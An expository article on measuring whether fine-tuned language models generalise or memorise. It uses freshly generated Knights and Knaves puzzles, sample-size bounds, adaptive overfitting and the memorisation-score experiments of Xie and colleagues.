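# Testing fine-tuned language models on fresh samples to tell generalisation from memorisation

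## What the test asks, and why training scores cannot answer it

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each token (a word or word fragment) in its vocabulary is to come next. It produces answers by adding one token at a time. The probabilities depend on millions or billions of numbers called parameters, which training adjusts. *SoK* (Hartmann, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of what language models store, describes the usual stages of training. Developers first pretrain the model only to predict the next token in a huge body of web pages, books and other documents. Then they fine-tune it by training it further on a much smaller set of prompts and the responses they want (supervised fine-tuning). They may also let the model make its own attempts and reinforce the ones that earn a high reward (reinforcement fine-tuning).

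Suppose a model is fine-tuned on a thousand logic puzzles and now solves every one of them. It may have memorised the thousand answers, or it may have learned to solve logic puzzles. Hartmann and colleagues point out that we cannot tell which from a correct answer. The natural way to find out is to test the model on puzzles it has not seen, which is easy if a program wrote the training puzzles, because the same program can write more.

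The *generative process* is the program that generates the puzzles, including its random choices. An *instance* is one puzzle with its answer. The *training sample* is the set of instances used for fine-tuning, and a *fresh sample* is a set of new instances drawn from the same process that were not used in fine-tuning. The *generalisation gap* is accuracy on the training sample minus accuracy on a fresh sample.

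### A puzzle and its altered version

Knights and Knaves puzzles take place on an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. A visitor hears what some inhabitants say and has to work out who is a knight and who is a knave. In a small example, A says, "B is a knave," and B says, "We are both knaves."

If B were a knight, B's statement would be true and B would be a knave, which is a contradiction. So B is a knave and the statement is a lie, which means they are not both knaves. A must therefore be a knight, which fits A's statement, since it is true.

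Changing a few words of B's statement reverses both answers. A says the same thing as before, but B now says, "At least one of us is a knave." If B were a knave, this statement would be false and neither of them would be a knave, which is a contradiction. So B is a knight and the statement is true, which means A is the knave. A's claim about B is then false, as a knave's claim should be.

The same result comes out mechanically. A combination of roles is a solution if every knight's statement is true under it and every knave's is false, and with two people there are only four combinations to try:

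| A is a | B is a | A: "B is a knave" | B: "We are both knaves" | B: "At least one of us is a knave" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| knight | knight | fails | fails | fails |
| knight | knave | fits | fits | fails |
| knave | knight | fits | fails | fits |
| knave | knave | fails | fails | fails |

N people have 2^N possible combinations of roles, so a computer has only 256 cases to check for eight people. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) used this to build a puzzle generator in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*. It gives each person a random statement made from "and", "or", "not", implication and equivalence, up to a set size. A solver finds the roles that fit, and another module puts the puzzle into English with random names and wordings. A perturber then replaces one statement, or part of one, with a newly drawn one and ensures that the solution changes. This kind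 of change is called a *local perturbation*, and B's second statement above is an example.

### Two models with the same training score

Two models fine-tuned on the same thousand puzzles could both score 100% on them while using different methods. One could be a lookup table that stores the text of each puzzle with its answer and guesses when it finds no match. The other could work through the cases as described above. However many times we tested them on those thousand puzzles, their scores would be the same.

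On new puzzles, the reasoner still gets everything right, but the table has no entry to return and has to guess. If the puzzles have eight people and all 256 answers are equally common, its guesses are right about once in 256 tries. A table that instead returns the answer to the most similar stored puzzle does worse than guessing on the altered puzzle above. It finds the original puzzle and returns that answer, that A is a knight and B is a knave, which is wrong about both.

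A real model has ample room to store a table of answers, though nobody expects it to be literally a table. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-style models on random strings, which have no pattern to learn, and estimated that the models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. The answer to an eight-person puzzle is eight bits, one for each person, so a thousand answers take 8,000 bits, or about 2,200 parameters. One of the models that Xie and colleagues fine-tuned has eight billion parameters. It would also need to store enough of each puzzle to recognise it, and fine-tuning may not use capacity as fully as training from scratch does, but the model has more than a million times as many parameters as the answers alone require.

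### Networks that fitted random labels

A model can score perfectly on its training data without learning anything that generalises. The classic demonstration comes from image recognition. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced the label of every training image in CIFAR-10 with one chosen at random. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as aeroplanes, cats and trucks. After the change, one picture of a cat might be labelled a truck and the next a frog, so nothing in an image could help to predict its label.

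The networks fitted the random labels anyway. One of them, a small version of the Inception architecture with about 1.6 million parameters, reached 100% training accuracy on these labels but 9.78% on test images, about what guessing among ten classes would give. With the true labels and the same settings, it reached 100% in training and 85.75% on test images. The training score was therefore the same whether or not the labels had any relation to the images. Training on random labels required no retuning and took only a small constant factor longer. On ImageNet, with over a million images in a thousand categories, a larger network fitted 95.20% of the random labels.

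This upset the standard theory of why learning works. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, set that theory out in terms that carry over directly. Write D for the process that produces pairs of a question X and its correct answer Y, and h for the trained model. The model's *true risk* is the probability that it gets a newly drawn question wrong:

L_D(h) = P[h(X) ≠ Y], with (X, Y) drawn from D.

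A model h's *empirical error* L_S(h) is the share of the training sample S that it gets wrong. The classical theorems guarantee that this is close to its error on fresh samples, provided that the class of models the training could have produced is simple enough. If the class can fit any labels, the theorems give no useful guarantee. According to newer explanations, training tends to find simple solutions among the many that fit perfectly. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that no theorem connects this kind of simplicity, which is a property of the individual model, to a small gap between the two errors.

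So for now researchers have to measure the gap. In most applications D is unknown, and they have to rely on held-out data. When the data comes from a generative process, D is a program that anyone can run to draw a fresh sample, and the error rate on that sample is a direct estimate of L_D(h).

### Storing and working out in one model

The lookup table and the reasoner are extremes, and a model can fall between them. Zhang and colleagues already had evidence of such a mixture. When they randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted the training set perfectly, and their accuracy on test images fell steadily as the amount of noise increased. The networks had learned the patterns that remained in the data and memorised the rest.

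To speak of both at once one needs a definition of memorisation that does not simply mean "the opposite of generalisation". Hartmann and colleagues concede that there is no clear line between the two. Morris and colleagues offer one in terms of information. Their example is a model that correctly completes "What is 2^100?". The answer may have been in the training data, but anyone who can do arithmetic could produce it, so it should not count as memorised merely because the model gets it right. They therefore subtract whatever knowledge of the generative process would supply:

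memorisation = H(X | Θ) − H(X | Θ, Θ̂).

X is now the whole training sample, Θ is the generative process, Θ̂ is the trained model, and H is the remaining uncertainty in bits. The first term is how uncertain someone who knows the process is about which sample it produced. The second is how uncertain that person remains once they also have the model. The answer to a correctly labelled Knights and Knaves puzzle adds nothing to the difference, because it follows from the question. On this definition, the lookup table has memorised which puzzles were in the sample.

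Correct reasoning does not lead to a wrong answer, so a model that reproduces wrong answers from its training data is probably recalling them. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained a small language model on 40,000 sums of four-digit numbers and gave 5% of them a false total with every digit wrong. By the end of training, the model reproduced the false totals almost perfectly, judged by the first digit, and was also almost perfect on unseen sums. The memorised totals were spread over several parts of the input and intermediate results of the addition, rather than stored as in a lookup table. Xie and colleagues report a similar mixture of memorisation and generalisation in language models fine-tuned on Knights and Knaves puzzles.

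The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* explains how memorisation can be harmless. The model learns both the common structure and the oddities, and the oddities distort its answers only for similar questions. It uses the common structure to answer a new question that is unlike any it has memorised. In some cases memorisation may even help, because a model that memorises the penguin as an exception does not have to change its general representation of birds to fit it.

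A fresh sample therefore measures how well a model generalises, not how much it has stored, and a model that has stored a great deal can still score high. A low score shows that the model generalises poorly as it stands, but it may still have learned the rule. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained small networks on modular addition (addition that wraps round, like hours on a clock) with 80% of the training labels wrong. The rule barely showed in the networks' answers. When the researchers kept only the dominant frequency in each neuron's weights, accuracy on unseen sums was nearly perfect. The networks had learned the rule, but the stored errors had masked it.

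### Three kinds of new test

"Puzzles it has never met" can mean several things, and how much a good score is worth depends on which.

The mildest test uses **new instances of known templates**. A template is what many instances share once names and numbers are removed. If the two islanders are called Zoe and Oliver instead of A and B but make the same statements, the text is new while the template is old. A lookup table that matches exact text would fail this test, but one that ignores names would pass. Large counts of possible instances can mislead. The generator in *BeyondBench* (2025), a benchmark of freshly made reasoning problems, can produce more than 10^20 Sudoku puzzles, but part of that number comes from permuting the digits. A single grid has 362,880 relabellings, which are all the same puzzle to anyone solving it.

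**New templates from the same process** are a harder test, because the model has to handle a logical structure it has not seen, although the same program generated the training sample. Zoe might now say, "If Oliver is a knight, then so am I," in a combination of statements that the training sample did not contain. The altered puzzle is one such case, deliberately kept close to a training instance. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025), a library of more than 100 problem generators, separates "stylistic" settings, which vary names, number formats and framing, from "structural" ones, which vary things like the depth of a proof. An ordinary fresh sample usually mixes new instances of old templates with new templates, in proportions that depend on how many templates the process has.

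A **changed-process test** takes its instances from a different generative process, chosen so that the same reasoning still gives the right answer. Such a test is useful because every generating program has quirks. Suppose a generator happened to make the last speaker a knave in nine puzzles out of ten. A model that always marked the last speaker as a knave would be right about that person 90% of the time, on the training sample and on every fresh sample from that generator, without using the statements at all. Liu and Lu make the general point that high test accuracy alone does not distinguish a true rule from such a shortcut. Testing on puzzles from a second generator without the quirk would expose the shortcut. Testing a model trained on three-person puzzles with eight-person ones might also expose it, but a failure there is harder to interpret, because the model may have relied on a shortcut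 or may have the right method and make mistakes in longer arguments.

### What a known process offers

Most test sets are fixed collections of questions that people wrote or gathered from exams and websites. The questions run out, and once they are public they can end up in the next model's training data, a problem known as contamination. A generator can be run again to produce new questions. For *ArgGYM*, a set of tasks about weighing conflicting arguments, Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues (2026) publish both 1,440 fixed instances, so that everyone can compare models on the same questions, and the generators, so that anyone can draw new ones.

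The supply of fresh samples can be limited. Random generation alone does not guarantee that every sample is new, although Stojanovski and colleagues write that their method ensures no two generated instances are identical. Xie and colleagues estimate that their process can produce about 10^24 different eight-person puzzles, but there are so few two-person puzzles that they used only 200 for training instead of the usual 1,000. New draws from such a small set will often repeat old ones, and the lookup table will answer the repeats correctly unless someone removes them.

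The second advantage concerns the answers. For *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) took parts of fifteen popular benchmarks and checked by hand every question that at least one leading model got wrong. Of 300 questions from GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics problems, they removed 26 as badly posed and corrected the answer to one more. One of the removed questions contradicts itself, giving ten cattle stalls at the start and twenty by the end. For most of the benchmarks, such faults caused more than half of the models' apparent failures. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) adds that answers are seldom revisited after release, and that builders of later benchmarks copy the errors along with the questions.

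A generator computes its answers, so they are right if the program is right, but the program can be wrong. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested models on generated puzzles and reported that accuracy collapsed as the puzzles grew. In one puzzle, pairs of people cross a river in a boat that, for the larger versions, holds three. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) pointed out that with such a boat the puzzle has no solution for more than five pairs, so the models had been failing at impossible puzzles. An error like this is worse than a bad question in a collection, because it makes every puzzle of that size invalid, and drawing a larger sample does not help. Deveci and colleagues guarded against such errors by recomputing their stored results with a separately written program, which gave the same result in all 11,400 cases they compared.

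Finally, researchers can adjust the difficulty of generated problems. In Knights and Knaves, they can change the number of people or the size of their statements while keeping the other fixed, which a collection of exam questions rarely allows. However, these settings control a problem's structure, which only roughly determines how hard it is for a model. Deveci and colleagues likewise describe their fifteen levels as increasingly rich in structure, not as a calibrated scale of difficulty.

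## The statistics of a fresh sample

Once a fine-tuned model is fixed, its accuracy under the generative process is the probability p that it solves a newly drawn instance, or 1 − L_D(h) in the notation above. Suppose we draw n fresh instances and score each one 1 if the model solves it and 0 if it doesn't. Each score has probability p of being 1, so its expected value is p, and the average of the n scores has the same expected value. The average is therefore an *unbiased* estimate of p, which means that it may be too high or too low in any one sample but has no tendency in either direction.

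Training accuracy is also an average of ones and zeros, but the model depends on the instances it is scored on. Schmidt (2023), in *Testing for Overfitting*, points out that a different training sample would have produced a different model, so the results on the training instances are not independent measurements of one fixed model. For this reason, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) fixes the classifier before drawing the data in its proof of the standard guarantee for held-out data.

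*Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2025) illustrates the direction of the error with an analogy. A coach has to pick an archer for a competition and lets each candidate shoot once. If a thousand poor archers turn up, each with a one in a hundred chance of hitting the bull's-eye, at least one is practically certain to hit it. The coach picks that archer, whose next shot still has a one in a hundred chance. Fine-tuning similarly picks one setting of the parameters from an enormous range because it does well on the training sample, and testing the model on a fresh sample is like having the chosen archer shoot again.

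The generalisation gap, which is the training score minus the score on the fresh sample, estimates how far the training score overstates p. The training score covers every training instance, so if the model always gives the same answer to the same question, any sampling error in the gap comes from the fresh sample. The gap needs to be read together with the two scores, since a model that falls from 100% to 52% has the same gap as one that falls from 60% to 12%.

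A gap of zero does not show that the model memorised nothing. A model that works out every puzzle and also stores the training answers scores 100% on both samples. The addition model in the previous section, for example, was almost perfect on new sums but also reproduced some 2,000 false totals from its training data. A model that gets every answer wrong on both samples also has a gap of zero.

### How many instances are enough

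An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 limits how far the measured accuracy p̂ is likely to be from p. For n independent draws and any margin ε,

P(|p̂ − p| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2ε²n).

To find the sample size for a given margin, set the right-hand side equal to the risk δ one is willing to take and solve for n:

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For a margin of 5 points at 95% confidence, ε and δ are both 0.05. Dividing ln(40), about 3.689, by 0.005 gives 737.8, so 738 instances are enough. The formula does not include the size of the training sample, the number of parameters or the number of possible puzzles. Because the margin is squared, a margin of 1 point takes 25 times as many instances.

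Hoeffding's bound holds for every sample size and every value of p, so it usually gives a wider margin than necessary. The usual approximation takes 1.96 standard errors on either side of p̂, where the standard error is √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). Xie and colleagues test on 100 puzzles of each size, and one of their fine-tuned models solved 52% of the eight-person puzzles. The standard error is 5 points, which gives a margin of roughly 10 points either way, so the model's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 62%. A sample of this size is enough to distinguish the model from one that gets nearly everything wrong, but not to rank it against one that scores 57%.

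| Fresh instances | Margin by Hoeffding's bound (points) | Usual margin for a score near 50% (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.6 | 9.8 |
| 738 | 5.0 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.3 | 3.1 |
| 18,445 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

Hoeffding's bound is far too cautious for rates near 0% or 100%. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) calculates how many questions it takes to show that a model gives ridiculous answers less than 0.052% of the time. Hoeffding's bound requires about ten million, while the Chernoff bound, which takes account of how rare the event is, requires fewer than 10,000. Similarly, if a model solves all 738 puzzles, Hoeffding's bound only puts its error rate below 5%. But a model with an error rate of 0.41% would solve all 738 only one time in twenty, so we can put the error rate below 0.41% with 95% confidence.

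Schmidt uses Hoeffding's bound to test the gap between training accuracy and accuracy on the fresh sample. If a model's training accuracy is within 5 points of p, the gap measured on 738 fresh instances will exceed 10 points at most 5% of the time. A gap above 10 points is therefore good evidence that the training accuracy is more than 5 points from p.

### Could a stored answer come up again?

A lookup table can do well on a fresh sample only if the sample repeats stored puzzles or the table's guesses are lucky. We can calculate the probability of each for eight-person puzzles.

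There are roughly 10^24 puzzles of this size. Xie and colleagues generated 100,000 at random and estimated that about 30% have exactly one solution. The data set includes only puzzles of that kind, so there are about 3 × 10^23 possible puzzles. If all of them were equally likely, a fresh puzzle would match one of 1,000 stored puzzles with probability 1,000 / (3 × 10^23), or about 3 × 10^−21. For a test set of 100 fresh puzzles, the probability of at least one match would be about 3 × 10^−19.

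Some puzzles are more likely than others, because the generator picks the type of each statement at random, which makes a short statement such as "Zoe is a knave" much more common than any particular long one. But by a rough calculation from the published description, even the most common eight-person puzzle turns up less than once in 10^13 draws. If all 1,000 stored puzzles were that common, a fresh puzzle would still match one of them less than once in ten billion draws. Counting puzzles that differ only in the order of the people as the same also makes little difference. Eight people have 40,320 possible orders, which leaves at least 7 × 10^18 different puzzles.

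Blind guessing, with a 1 in 256 chance of success on each puzzle, would give an average of about 0.4 correct answers over 100 puzzles. Neither exact lookup nor guessing comes close to 52 correct answers.

Two-person puzzles are different because there are so few of them. Suppose a process could produce 1,000 two-person puzzles, all equally likely, and the training sample contained 200 of them. On average, a fifth of any new draw would then repeat the training sample. The lookup table would get all of these right and a quarter of the rest by guessing among the four possible answers. It would score 40% overall, compared with 25% if there were no repeats.

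In this case, 40% is p, the table's true accuracy under the process, including its stored answers. To measure accuracy on cases the model cannot have stored, testers have to remove the repeats. The score then estimates accuracy on the remaining puzzles that the process can produce. In a small space, these may not be typical, because the most common puzzles are the most likely to be in the training sample, and removing them leaves the rarer and often longer ones.

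### Keeping the sample fresh

The first precaution is to remove exact duplicates, and Xie and colleagues keep their training and test puzzles disjoint. Testing new templates, and not just new names and numbers, also requires putting all instances of a template into either training or the test, for example by using a hash, a short code computed from the template.

Random seeds can also make the test overlap with the training sample. A program's random choices usually come from a formula that starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed produces the same choices. The puzzle generator described above works this way, so someone who trains on seeds 0 to 999 and tests on seeds 900 to 1,099 has drawn half the test from the training sample. Using different seeds for training and testing prevents this, but two seeds can still produce the same puzzle by chance when few puzzles are possible,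 so one should still check for duplicates.

The remaining precaution is to avoid using test scores to tune the model. If a researcher tests a model, changes the training settings, tests again on the same puzzles and keeps whatever helped, they are choosing models partly for their luck on those puzzles. This is *adaptive overfitting*, in which the test set gradually becomes part of the training. Schmidt notes that there is little statistical difference between tuning settings on a test set and training on it.

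*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how much reusing held-out data can inflate a score. The experiment used 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random numbers as features and a label decided by a fair coin. No classifier can do better than 50% on such data. A simulated analyst looked for features that correlated with the label in the training data, kept those whose correlation had the same sign and was large enough in the held-out data, and combined the 500 strongest by vote. This classifier scored over 63% on the held-out data. Each selected feature had, by luck, matched the held-out labels slightly better than chance, and combining 500 of them raised the score by 13 points.

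The proposed remedy, an algorithm called Thresholdout, controls the analyst's access to the held-out data. For each model, it compares the training score with the held-out score. If the two are close, it returns the training score, so the analyst learns only that they are close. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. Once the budget runs out, it returns no more scores. In the experiment with random labels, the analyst who used Thresholdout no longer overfitted to the held-out data.

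No such machinery is needed if all the models are chosen in advance. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives the required size of a shared test set for T models as ln(2T/δ) / (2ε²). For ten models, with the same margin and confidence as before, this is 1,199 instances instead of 738. The formula fails when each model depends on the test results of the one before. The simplest safe option is then to draw a new test set of 1,199 instances for each model, or about 12,000 in total. The paper treats this as a baseline that usually needs too much data.

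A generator mostly removes this objection. The program can easily write 12,000 puzzles, and running the models takes no more compute than before, since each of the ten still answers 1,199 questions. Anyone who knows the generative process can therefore avoid adaptive overfitting by never using a test set twice.

It is less clear how much harm reuse does in practice. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, lists overfitting to benchmarks over time among critics' complaints. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* found little evidence of substantial overfitting in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions. It compared public rankings, based on data that participants had tested against repeatedly, with final rankings, based on data used only once. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) offers a partial explanation: when successive models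 give the same answers to most questions, testing many of them is less likely to produce a high score by luck than testing as many unrelated models. The experiment by Dwork and colleagues shows what can happen under unfavourable conditions, so it cannot be used to estimate what usually happens.

### Why twenty instances of one template are not twenty draws

Hoeffding's bound depends on the number of independent draws. Eight-person puzzles are close to independent, since nearly every puzzle has a different structure. Many other test sets consist of many instances of a few templates, so the number of questions overstates how much information the test contains.

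Suppose a word problem asks how many apples are left after someone gives some away, and a program changes the names and numbers to make twenty versions. A model that can solve one version will probably solve most of the others, and a model that misreads the problem will probably miss most of them. In the extreme case, where a model solves either all twenty versions or none, nineteen of the answers give no new information.

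Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, a set of school mathematics problems in 15 languages. It has 100 templates based on GSM8K questions, with 20 instances of each, so a model answers 2,000 questions per language. If the answers were independent, the standard error could not exceed 1.12 points. The measured standard error is 2.29 points, which gives a margin of about 4.5 points either way.

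Their analysis splits the variance of a model's score on a template into two parts. If q is the model's probability of solving an instance of a given template, and n is the number of instances per template, then

variance = σ²_template + E[q(1 − q)] / n.

The first part is the variation in q between templates, and the second is the chance variation from the particular instances drawn. The variance of the overall score is the sum of the two parts divided by the number of templates. Adding instances per template reduces only the second part. With 20 instances per template, the first part makes up 93% of the total, so even an unlimited number of instances would lower the standard error by only 3.4%, to about 2.2 points. Halving the standard error would take about 400 templates.

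Enevoldsen and colleagues estimate the effective number of draws at about 213, meaning that 213 original questions, each asked once, would give the same precision as the 2,000 generated ones. If the aim is only to rank models, ten templates are enough to put them in nearly the same order as all 100, with a rank correlation of 0.96.

The right standard error depends on what the score is meant to represent. The figure of 2.29 points treats the 100 templates as a sample from a larger supply of similar problems. If the score is meant to represent only accuracy on new instances of these 100 templates, differences between templates no longer add sampling error. Only the remaining 7% of the variance counts, and the standard error falls to about 0.6 points. The same 2,000 answers therefore measure accuracy on these templates much more precisely than accuracy on school mathematics problems of this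 kind. As the paper acknowledges, the extra instances also do not rule out memorisation of the templates themselves.

### When the answers are random

In the examples so far, each question had one correct answer that a good enough reasoner could work out. If the answers are partly random, even a perfect model's score has a limit, which we can calculate if we know the process that generates the answers.

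Consider a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, and a model fine-tuned on recorded sequences of its flips. Before each flip, the model gives a probability to heads and to tails. Its score is the average of −log₂ of the probability it gave to the side that came up, measured in bits, and lower is better. A model that always gives heads 0.7 scores 0.5146 bits when heads comes up and 1.7370 bits when tails does. Its average is

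0.7 × 0.5146 + 0.3 × 1.7370 = 0.881 bits per flip.

This number is the *entropy* of the coin. No other probabilities score lower on average on fresh flips. A model that gives heads 0.5 scores 1 bit, and one that gives it 0.9 scores 1.10 bits, because the penalty for each tails is large.

A model can score far below 0.881 on stored sequences. If it has memorised the flips and gives each recorded outcome a probability of 0.99, it scores about 0.01 bits. If it applied a stored sequence to fresh flips with the same confidence, it would be right only 58% of the time and would average 2.80 bits. A better model would recognise the stored sequences and use 0.7 for all other flips. It would score almost 0 on the training sample and 0.881 on a fresh one, the best possible result, even though it had memorised the whole training sample. Later methods use this kind of difference to measure memorisation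 in bits.

A model can still score below 0.881 on a single fresh sequence by luck, for instance when heads comes up unusually often. But it can seldom do much better than the true probabilities on the same sequence. Whatever method the model uses, the chance of beating them by at least k bits in total is at most 2^−k, so a lead of 20 bits occurs at most about once in a million sequences. This makes random answers a useful check on the test. If a model beats the true probabilities by hundreds of bits on supposedly new flips, the flips are almost certainly not new, and a reused seed would be the first thing to look for.

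### The guarantee covers only the process sampled

Everything above concerns accuracy under D, the process that supplied the fresh sample. A shortcut that works under D, such as the last-speaker rule, works on every fresh sample from D. Drawing a new test set for every decision keeps researchers from selecting models that got lucky on particular puzzles, but they can still select models that exploit the generator's quirks.

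Even without a shortcut, a high score under one process may be a poor predictor of the score under another. Suppose a generator produces a certain kind of puzzle once in 300 draws, and a model solves everything except that kind. The model's accuracy under this process is 99.7%, and it has about one chance in twelve of a perfect score on 738 fresh puzzles. It would score zero on a second generator that produces only that kind.

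## Experiments on language models fine-tuned on generated logic puzzles

The model that solved 52% of eight-person puzzles in the example above was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that Xie and colleagues fine-tuned on puzzles and answers without worked steps. It had solved 1% of such puzzles before fine-tuning. For about half of the eight-person training puzzles, fine-tuned models in the same study solved the original but failed when something in the puzzle changed. Much of the study is about how both results can be true.

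### Training data and altered puzzles

The researchers fine-tuned a separate model for each puzzle size from two to eight people, using 1,000 training puzzles for every size except the smallest. They trained GPT-4o-mini for only five epochs (passes through the training puzzles) because of cost, and Llama3-8B, an open model from Meta, for 50.

Some models were fine-tuned on only the questions and the final lists of roles, and others also on worked steps written by a program. The program takes the inhabitants one at a time and assumes that each is a knight. If that leads to a contradiction, it tries knave, and if neither role fits, it backtracks. In both cases, an answer counts as correct only if every person's role is right.

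The perturber makes six altered versions of a puzzle. Two change the logic, as described earlier, one by altering a whole statement and one by altering a single claim inside a statement, and both have a different solution from the original. The other four keep the logic and change the presentation by using unusual names, relabelling the roles (as saints and sinners, for example), reordering the statements, or swapping the definitions so that knaves tell the truth and knights lie.

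The absolute scores reflect the models available in 2024. Of the 17 models that the researchers tested without fine-tuning, the best solved at most 70% of two-person puzzles and 11% of eight-person ones. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, was an exception even then, solving 86% of the eight-person puzzles.

### A memorisation score from altered puzzles

A student who has learned an answer by heart will get the practised problem right and a slightly different one wrong. Xie and colleagues turn this into a number:

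memorisation score = accuracy × (1 − consistency ratio).

The consistency ratio is the share of correctly solved puzzles that the model still solves after a local perturbation. Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 training puzzles, and still solves 36 of those 90 after they are perturbed. Its consistency ratio is 36/90, or 0.4. Its memorisation score is 0.9 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.54, which means it solves 54 of the 100 puzzles only in their original form.

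The formula includes accuracy because a model that solves almost no puzzles can't have memorised many solutions. If it solves 5 puzzles out of 100 and still solves 2 of them after they are altered, its consistency ratio is also 0.4, but its score is 0.03. A low score is therefore a sign of reasoning only when accuracy is high.

If a model solves every training puzzle, its score is 1 minus its accuracy on the altered puzzles. This is a generalisation gap measured on close variants of the training puzzles instead of an ordinary fresh sample. When the alterations change the logic, the variants are a harder test than fresh puzzles for a model that copies the answer to the most similar stored puzzle.

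However, a solver can get a positive score without memorising anything. If it has a 50% chance of solving any puzzle, with independent errors, it will on average solve 50 of 100 puzzles and then 25 of those 50 after they are altered, for a score of 0.25. This is the highest average score for a solver with no memory and independent errors if the altered puzzles are as hard as the originals, because the average score is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of solving a puzzle, and this is never more than 0.25.

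The fine-tuned models scored about 0.5 on the eight-person training puzzles, well above that limit. They also generally scored higher on training puzzles than on test puzzles, which stored answers would explain but unreliability alone would not. Scores were higher for puzzles with more people, and higher when the logic changed than when only the wording did. The score counts any wrong answer to an altered puzzle, so it doesn't distinguish repeating the stored answer from making an unrelated mistake.

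When Xie and colleagues swapped the definitions of knight and knave, accuracy fell to nearly zero, and Llama3-8B's memorisation score rose to about 0.8. A model that overlooked the new definitions would usually answer wrongly however well it reasoned about the statements, so this score does not show that 80% of the puzzles were memorised. The researchers suspect that the models were biased by ordinary language, in which knights are honourable, and base their main conclusions on the other changes to the puzzles.

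### Accuracy on unseen puzzles rose too

Over the epochs, Llama3-8B's memorisation score rose, but the share of its solved puzzles that it failed after a change fell. An invented example shows how both can happen. Early in training, a model solves 20 of 100 puzzles but fails 16 of those when they are altered. Later it solves 95 and fails 48 of those when they are altered. The score has tripled from 0.16 to 0.48, while the failing share has dropped from 80% to 51%, and the number of puzzles the model can solve in both forms has grown from 4 to 47. The score can therefore rise even as reasoning improves, because the model solves more puzzles overall.

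The models also improved on puzzle sizes they had not trained on. The researchers trained models on each size separately, from two to eight people, and tested them on all the other sizes. In most combinations, the fine-tuned model did better than the original. Improvements were larger on puzzles with up to six people. Stored answers to three-person puzzles would not help with five-person puzzles, so this result adds to the evidence from the ordinary fresh-sample score. It is a weak changed-process test, though, because the same program generates the statements with the same limits on complexity.

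After fine-tuning on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with answers only, GPT-4o-mini solved 52% of new eight-person puzzles and about 90% of four- and five-person puzzles. Llama3-8B, trained in the same way, solved 87% of three-person puzzles. The 52% score understates how often GPT-4o-mini identified individual roles correctly, because a puzzle counted as solved only if all eight roles were right. If errors on the eight people were independent, a model would need to get each role right about 92% of the time to solve 52% of the puzzles.

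Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have learned shortcut rules that solve only some of the puzzles. In one of their five-person examples, Isabella says that Alexander is a knight if and only if he is a knave. That can never be true, so Isabella is a knave. Alexander calls her a knight, so he is a knave too, and the other three roles follow one by one, with no need to test an assumption and withdraw it. A model that could only spot an impossible statement and follow its consequences would solve this puzzle but fail on those that need case analysis. The reported scores do not show whether the 52% were mostly puzzles of the easier kind.

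### Worked steps and repeated training

Training on worked steps generally helped GPT-4o-mini, especially with 10,000 puzzles, but Llama3-8B struggled to learn from them with 1,000. After training on worked solutions to eight-person puzzles, GPT-4o-mini did badly on two-person ones because it sometimes repeated the same assumptions and never reached a conclusion. A low score on a changed test therefore doesn't always mean that the model lacks a method for solving the puzzles.

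*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) compares training on answers alone with training that includes worked steps, using models of 20 to 680 million parameters and puzzles whose answer is a sequence of moves against an opponent. Training on answers alone gave better accuracy on a single attempt. For the larger models, including worked steps gave the best chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts, particularly on harder puzzles. Part of the reason for the difference may be that, when the steps are included, the answer makes up only a small fraction of the words the model learns to predict.

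Memorisation and test accuracy also rose together in later experiments outside logic puzzles. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) held the number of training updates fixed and varied how many times the model trained on each worked solution. Olmo3-7B, an open model, scored 12 to 26 percentage points higher on competition mathematics and graduate science questions after 128 passes through 400 solutions than after one pass through 51,200. The gains levelled off once the model could predict nearly every token of its training solutions.

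Much of this may come from the models finishing more of their answers. They finished only 24% within the length limit after a single pass, compared with 89% after 32 passes, and an unfinished answer scores nothing. More repetition sometimes lowered accuracy. The smaller Qwen3-4B peaked at 29.1% average accuracy after 8 passes and fell to 12.4% after 128. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that as fine-tuning goes on, models assign less and less probability to correct reference solutions of test questions, even while their test accuracy stays high.

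### Probing the model's intermediate results

If a model works out the roles, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer should show signs of it. Xie and colleagues looked for these signs with probes, simple classifiers that take those numbers as input. They gave 200 correct and 200 incorrect statements, each consisting of a puzzle and a claim about one person's role, to versions of Llama3-8B fine-tuned on answers alone. At every layer, they fitted a logistic regression to separate the correct statements from the incorrect ones.

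The probes' accuracy was close to perfect around the 14th and 15th layers of the fine-tuned model, but usually below 90% in the original model. For puzzles with more people, the probes exceeded 85% accuracy only at later layers, as one would expect if larger puzzles took more computation.

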